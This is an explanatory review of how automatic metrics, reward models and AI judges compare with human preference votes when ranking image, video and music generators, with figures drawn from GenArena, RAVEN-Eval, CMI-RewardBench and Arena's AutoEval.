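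The mismatch shows even for preservation, the quality they ought to measure best. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) tested many settings of one editing model. SSIM outside the edited area varied from setting to setting, while an AI judge that looked only for changes nobody had asked for saw no difference until SSIM fell below about 0.76. *EditHF-1M* (2026) measured pair accuracy against people:

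| What people judged | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the rest of the picture | 67% | 66% |
| Visual quality | 60% | 59% |
| Following the instruction | 56% | 56% |

### Charts and diagrams

Charts are a harder test because a chart can look fine but have the wrong numbers. *Factuality Matters* (Zhuo, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,714 charts, tables, graphs, puzzles and mathematical and scientific figures, and a metric called StructScore.

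1. GPT-5, a language model that can read images, describes the correct picture in detail and turns the description into short questions with one answer each, such as the height of a particular bar.
2. It answers the same questions from the generated picture, without multiple choice, so that guessing earns little.
3. It compares the answers, allowing a 10% error on numbers, and the score is the share that match.

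The first version scored only about 80% on the correct pictures. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the unclear questions, which raised the score to over 95%. For edits, they separated questions about what should stay the same from questions about what should change, and gave the second group 90% of the weight so that a model couldn't score well by changing nothing.

They then collected human comparisons through Rapidata, converted them to Elo scores and calculated each metric's Pearson correlation with those scores, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. StructScore's correlation was 0.92 with GPT-5 as the judge and 0.87 with Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. SSIM's was 0.70 and PSNR's was 0.69. On charts alone, SSIM's correlation was 0.55.

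The gap between the methods is probably real, but the correlations on both sides may be inflated. The researchers compared several weightings and chose 90% because it fitted the human scores best, so 0.92 is a little high. The pixel metrics may look better than they are because of one very weak model, UniWorld-V1. Its PSNR was 8.2, while the other 14 models scored between 15.5 and 25.6, and an outlier like that can raise a Pearson correlation considerably. PSNR did badly among the stronger models. GPT-Image, for example, came fourth of 15 on StructScore but 13th on PSNR, presumably because it redraws the whole picture when it edits.

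A question-based score is easy to apply to a chart because questions about a chart have right answers, but nobody can write a list of right answers for a watercolour of a harbour.

### What the older metrics are still good for

The main argument for these metrics is that they cost less than human votes. Confirming a 10-point Elo gap takes about 12,700 direct votes, and a team that saves a new version of its model every few hours can't buy that many each time. FID and CLIPScore need only computing time, and anyone with the same images gets the same number. They are also more trustworthy for comparing versions of one model than models from different companies, because a metric's bias toward a certain style affects all the versions about equally.

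Even then, a team has to find out why a score changed. *SD3.5-Flash* (2025), the report on a faster version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, used 30,000 images for such checks. The model's FID was worse than its rivals', though its other scores remained competitive. Its developers traced this to the larger model they had trained it to imitate, which also had a worse FID than the one the rivals imitated.

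A metric stops being an independent check once developers train toward it. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) notes that developers often tune fast generators toward FID, so a low FID is weaker evidence of quality for these models than for models not tuned that way.

Metrics can also catch faults that voters overlook. A pixel comparison outside the edited area will flag a slight change to a background face, and a question-based score will flag a bar of the wrong height in an attractive chart. The clearest case is lack of variety, which votes on single outputs don't penalise. FID includes variety in its score, though not very precisely. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) reports a study in which people saw whole sets of images and chose the set that better matched the diversity of a reference set. FID had a correlation of 0.50 with their choices, compared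 with 0.29 for recall, a metric designed specifically to measure variety.

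## Human rankings against reward models and AI judges

Reward models, unlike FID or CLIPScore, learn directly from votes. AI judges are general models that researchers ask to compare outputs, much as a voting site asks its raters to. Both can score a generator that has no votes yet, so in principle they could rank it on release day.

### Training a reward model on votes

The Bradley-Terry model gives each generator one strength. A reward model instead computes a strength s(x, y) for every output y, using the output itself and its prompt x, and puts it into the same logistic formula:

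P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x, A) − s(x, B))))

*BaseReward* (2025) describes the usual construction. Developers take a model that already handles images and text, remove the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, and replace it with one that outputs a single number. They then show it pairs of outputs from past votes and adjust it to reduce

loss = −log P(rater prefers the output that won)

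If a reward model gives poster A a score of 1.2 and poster B a score of 0.4, it predicts a 69% chance that a rater picks A. The loss is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B, so a surprising vote changes the model more than an expected one.

A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between its scores for two outputs from the same prompt, so training doesn't determine whether a harbour scene that scores 2 is better than a bakery logo that scores 1.

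Developers often supplement a small number of human votes with cheaper labels. Researchers first trained the music reward model in *CMI-RewardBench* on about 110,000 pairs of clips labelled by Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process sound. They then trained it on 6,647 human judgments, about 6% as many. The model matched 64% of Music Arena votes after the first stage and 73% after the second.

### Asking an AI judge

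An AI judge needs no training on votes. Researchers give a vision-language model the prompt, the outputs and written instructions. In single-output judging, the model grades each output separately, for example from 0 to 10, and the output with the higher grade wins. In pairwise judging, the model receives both outputs at once and picks the better one.

*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. Its pairwise instructions for image editing list four criteria: following the request, preserving the source picture, general quality and legible text. The judge has to give reasons under each criterion before it chooses. The instructions also tell it to ignore the order of the pictures. As a further safeguard, the researchers ask twice, with the pictures swapped, and record a win only if the judge picks the same picture both times. Otherwise each model gets half a win. A Bradley-Terry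 fit turns the results into Elo scores.

### From GenAI-Bench to GenArena

AI judges were poor at predicting human preferences in 2024. Jiang and colleagues released filtered votes from GenAI-Arena as a test called GenAI-Bench and measured how often vision-language models agreed with them. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the voters 49.19% of the time on average across image generation, image editing and video. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 48.94%, and the best open model 31.17%. The judges chose among four answers (A better, B better, both good, both bad), so random guessing would score about 25%.

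Later studies mostly keep only the pairs with a clear winner, which raises the score for guessing to 50%, so newer figures look better partly because the test is easier. *RubricRM* (2026) also found mismatched images and wrong preference labels in GenAI-Bench and added a corrected version. Debatable and wrong votes also limit the score. Jiang and colleagues reviewed 303 votes and found 76% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 7% wrong. A judge with excellent taste would match about 85% of the votes: all of the first group, perhaps half of the second and none of the third.

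Li and colleagues tested open judges on the GenAI-Bench pairs that had a winner. They also used the editing benchmark from *EditScore* (2025), which covers 13 kinds of edit by 11 models, and the video comparisons in VideoGen-RewardBench. Each cell below gives pair accuracy in percent, first for single-output judging and then for pairwise judging.

| Judge | Images, GenAI-Bench | Editing, GenAI-Bench | Editing, *EditScore* | Video, GenAI-Bench | Video, VideoGen-RewardBench |
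|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.1, 60.5 | 73.4, 83.9 | 58.3, 83.7 | 62.0, 73.3 | 57.0, 61.5 |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 48.2, 54.7 | 73.2, 81.3 | 68.3, 87.2 | 63.0, 76.6 | |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7, 61.9 | 66.4, 83.1 | 53.4, 75.0 | | |
| UnifiedReward, trained on preferences | 64.2, 67.0 | 81.5, 82.5 | 75.0, 73.3 | 69.1, 78.6 | 73.6, 78.8 |

Pairwise judging was more accurate in every case except UnifiedReward on the *EditScore* pairs. Accuracy was highest for editing, where a judge can check whether the requested change happened, and lowest for plain image generation, where more depends on taste.

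Part of the improvement comes from how ties were counted. On the *EditScore* pairs, Qwen3-VL gave both pictures the same grade 23.5% of the time, and Li and colleagues counted every tie as a mistake. Breaking the ties at random would have raised single-output accuracy from 58% to 70%, so nearly half of the 25-point gain comes from forcing the model to choose.

A similar adjustment applies to their test of a tie button. When the judge could call a tie, it did so on almost 40% of the pairs for which people had a preference, and its accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% when it had to choose. The researchers call this a "laziness bias". But on the pairs where it didn't call a tie, it was right about 89% of the time. Splitting its ties evenly would give an accuracy of roughly 74%, so forcing a choice adds about ten points rather than 29.

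Li and colleagues also conclude that open judges beat the best proprietary ones. GPT-5 reached 75.5% on the *EditScore* pairs, compared with GLM's 87.2%, but it graded one picture at a time. The result shows the advantage of GLM's pairwise method, and GPT-5 might well have gained as much from it.

### Repeated runs and whole rankings

The same judge can give different answers to the same question because these models choose their words partly at random. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL 8B five times on each pair and treated the runs as five raters. Krippendorff's alpha was as follows, with ImgEdit and GEdit-Bench being two more sets of editing prompts:

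| Pairs | Single-output judging | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| *EditScore* | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| ImgEdit | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| GEdit-Bench | 0.52 | 0.66 |

If both answers are equally common, an alpha of 0.66 means two runs still disagree on about one pair in six. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that made the same mistakes in every run would be perfectly consistent.

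The paper's best-known result compares rankings. For seven editing models, Li and colleagues set the order from each method beside Arena's image-editing ranking:

| Model | Rank by Arena votes | Rank by pairwise judge | Rank by single-output grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT Image 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
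| Bagel | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Step1X-Edit | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Spearman correlation with Arena | | 0.86 | 0.36 |

The two methods in this comparison used different judges, with GPT-4.1 grading single outputs and Qwen3-VL 8B judging pairs, and the researchers took most of the single-output grades from three other papers. The correlations are also imprecise because they cover only seven models. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to nearly 1 for the higher correlation and from −0.6 to 0.9 for the lower. The pair accuracies, which come from the same judges under both methods, are better evidence for pairwise judging. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, also warned that Spearman correlation ignores the uncertainty in the rankings. Swapping two nearly tied models lowers it as much as swapping two neighbours that are far apart in quality.

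Li and colleagues used a larger judge, Qwen3-VL 32B, and 6,086 prompts for their own leaderboard. The judge's correlation with Arena was 0.87 for basic edits and 0.80 for edits that require reasoning, but only 0.50 for tasks that combine several source images. The 0.50 figure covers nine models, and more than half of the disagreement comes from one of them, GPT Image 1, which the judge ranked second and Arena's voters ranked eighth.

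The researchers attribute the gap to Arena's simpler prompts, which is plausible because Arena's list doesn't rank models on multi-image tasks. They also compared the judge with human choices on individual pairs, and it agreed with them on 66.3% of the multi-image pairs, slightly below its 68.1% on basic edits. The judge may therefore be about as good on multi-image tasks as on others. The correlation of 0.50 can't confirm this, but a ranking of the same models by human votes on the same multi-image prompts could.

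### Good rankings from weak single judgments

A judge that is right on about 68% of pairs can evidently produce a ranking close to the human one. *MSBench* (Huang et al., November 2026) found nearly the same combination for videos with several shots. The benchmark averages 11 automatic measurements, four of them from an AI judge. Its ranking of 14 systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 0.90) with a ranking from 600 human judgments. The benchmark's score predicted the preferred video in 67.1% of pairs, while one annotator's choice predicted another's in 77.0%.

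The human figure comes from only 74 comparisons, so the true value could be anywhere from about 67% to 87%. A model could also exceed it. On one benchmark, the correlation between human raters is 0.42, but a scorer that captured everything the raters have in common would have a correlation of about 0.65 (the square root of 0.42) with any one of them. *EditReward* (2025), a reward model for image editing trained on 200,000 preference pairs, uses the 0.42 as a practical upper bound.

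Choosing the better of two clips by *MSBench* score goes against the viewer's preference about one time in three. The score is therefore a poor way to pick the final cut of an advertisement, though it could still help discard the worst of many drafts. In a ranking of systems, these errors largely average out if they affect all systems equally.

A judge whose errors favour one system can give that system a false lead. Suppose people like models A and B equally, and a judge disagrees with them on 33 of every 100 pairs. If 20 of those errors favour A and 13 favour B, the judge picks A 57 times, which gives A a false lead of 49 Elo points. A judge with the same pair accuracy but evenly divided errors would show no lead, so a publisher needs to know which system a judge's errors favour as well as how often it errs.

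Huang and colleagues repeated the four AI-judged measurements with a judge from a different company. The final ranking barely changed (correlation 0.996), partly because the other seven measurements stayed the same. The two judges often disagreed on single videos, and their scores for whether motion looked physically plausible had a correlation of only 0.26.

The benchmark's agreement with people was also highest for qualities that can be checked. Across systems, it was 0.98 for the timing of cuts but 0.51 for aesthetic quality. The overall correlation with human preferences also depends on how the four groups of measurements are weighted, and with random weights it mostly fell between 0.53 and 0.90.

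### Rubrics for video judges

Instructions written for each prompt can improve an AI judge. *RAVEN-Eval* (Jia, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 video generators on 250 tasks and gave the judges a rubric for each task, listing the details the video should show. Three AI judges compared each pair of videos once in each order, using eight still frames per video. The researchers measured how well the resulting text-to-video ranking agreed with rankings from Artificial Analysis, Arena and five experts.

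| Method | Experts | Artificial Analysis | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, with rubric | 0.872 | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| Pairwise, without rubric | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| One video at a time, with rubric | 0.672 | 0.455 | 0.622 |
| VideoScore, a trained scorer | 0.723 | 0.611 | 0.595 |
| LOVE, a trained scorer | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.734 |

Rubrics helped and grading videos one at a time hurt, as in GenArena. For videos generated from an image, the correlation was 0.851 with Artificial Analysis and 0.714 with Arena.

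The choice of tasks favours some generators. Jia and colleagues kept only tasks on which, according to a small AI judge, Seedance 2 Fast did acceptably and LTX 2.3 Fast did badly. This produces tasks that separate models, but it also biases the test against LTX 2.3 Fast. Eight frames are also too few to show a brief flaw in motion. All the videos were silent, so the ranking can't replace votes on clips with sound.

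The researchers also tested 13 judges separately. On text-to-video, Claude Opus 4.6 had a correlation of 0.853 with the experts, and Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, had 0.423. Newer judges weren't always better, as Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.680 on tasks that continue from an opening picture, against 0.789 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A publisher who upgrades the judge therefore has to check it against people again, and has to rejudge the old pairs to keep the scores comparable.

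### Music reward models

General AI models are weaker judges of music. On 500 pairs of clips in *CMI-RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Pro picked the clip that humans had labeled more musical 65.8% of the time. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 70.0% of the time, and the paper's own reward model 78.2%. When three annotators judged the test pairs again, they agreed with the original labels 75.2% of the time.

The reward model's lead over people is less impressive than it looks because it was trained on labels collected in the same project. On votes from Music Arena, which it hadn't trained on, its accuracy was 73.4%, about the same as SongEval (73.9%), an earlier scorer built on ratings of full-length songs, and a few points above Gemini 2.5 Pro (69.8%). To predict a particular audience's taste, a developer would probably do better to collect a few thousand votes from that audience than to switch to a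 larger general model.

### Arena's AutoEval

Arena has the most votes to learn from. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena began publishing AutoEval scores on July 30, 2026. These scores are produced in four steps and rank new models before people have voted on them.

1. Arena samples real prompts and the responses that other models gave to them.
2. It runs the new model on the same prompts.
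3. A reward model scores both responses and turns the difference into a fractional vote, such as 0.69 of a win for the new model.
4. Arena combines these votes with human votes on the other models and calculates scores in the usual way.

This takes under an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes arrive.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The ranking correlation with live votes was above 0.98, and most scores fell within the live confidence intervals. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15.

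These results are much stronger than those of the AI judges above, but a correlation of 0.98 is still compatible with a typical error of about 10 points if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 50 points. That error is small enough to place a new model in the right part of the list, but too large to determine which model is first when the top two are a few points apart.

Arena trained a reward model on more than 3 million pairs of images and reports that it was over 9 points more accurate than the next best scorer of its type on MMRB2, a public benchmark from Meta. This is good evidence that the model predicts single choices well, but it doesn't show how closely an image ranking based on its scores would follow the human ranking.

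### Newer models, old biases and training

A scorer can lose accuracy when generators improve past the examples it was trained on. Arena's test covers about three months of new models at most, and Arena says it has to keep retraining because voters' preferences shift and differences between models become subtler. Scorers built for other material do much worse. When Huang and colleagues tried several on their generated videos, two trained on photographs, the LAION aesthetic predictor and MUSIQ, had correlations of 0.10 and 0.19 with human ratings, compared with 0.46 for the best aesthetic scorer. One built to detect physical errors had a correlation of about zero.

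Reward models also learn whatever else sways voters, such as the preference for attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues found in most of the reward models they tested. Arena's correlation of 0.98 can't reveal such a bias, because the votes on both sides of the comparison contain it.

Li and colleagues warn that a general AI judge may also carry stereotypes from its training data into a ranking, and they cite studies in which judges favoured their own outputs. Their results show no sign of such favouritism. The Qwen judge ranked Qwen-Image-Edit eighth among the 11 models it shared with Arena's list for basic edits, two places lower than voters did.

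Training a generator against a scorer is a more serious problem, as it is with FID, because the score can then rise faster than the quality. Developers build many reward models for this kind of training.

An experiment in *CMI-RewardBench* shows a mild version of this. The researchers generated ten clips for each of 2,183 prompts with two music generators and used their reward model to pick the best of one, three or ten. For MusicGen, scores from other automatic scorers rose as the number of candidates increased. Listeners' preferences didn't rise steadily, and choosing from ten Stable Audio clips was hardly better than choosing from three. People also preferred real recordings to every selection. Picking from ten candidates optimizes for the reward model's score much less strongly than thousands of rounds of training.

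Testing whether training with a reward model improved a model requires new human votes. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* trained copies of one small chatbot with different reward models, put them on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 new votes. An image generator trained on Arena votes would need the same test before anyone relied on its AutoEval score, because the generator and the scorer would have learned from the same votes.

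### When fresh votes are needed

A developer can reasonably use automatic rankings instead of human votes to compare versions of its own generator during development, if it hasn't trained those versions against the scorer. Automatic rankings can also narrow a large pool of candidates to a few for people to vote on, which is one of the uses Arena suggests for AutoEval. For questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a sign has the right words, an AI judge may need only an occasional human check.

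New human votes are needed when the gap is smaller than about 10 to 15 points, when the task is new to the scorer, and when the developer trained the generator with that scorer or a similar one. They are also needed for any claim about what a particular audience likes.

A team can combine the two. It runs the judge on a very large number of pairs, collects human votes on a random sample of them, and uses the sample to estimate and correct the judge's lean. For two closely matched models, this reduces the number of human votes needed by up to

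share saved = (2a − 1)²

where a is the judge's pair accuracy. At 67.1%, the *MSBench* figure, the saving is 12%, so the 515 votes needed to confirm a 50-point gap fall to about 455. At 83.7%, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the *EditScore* pairs, the saving is 45% and the number falls to about 280.
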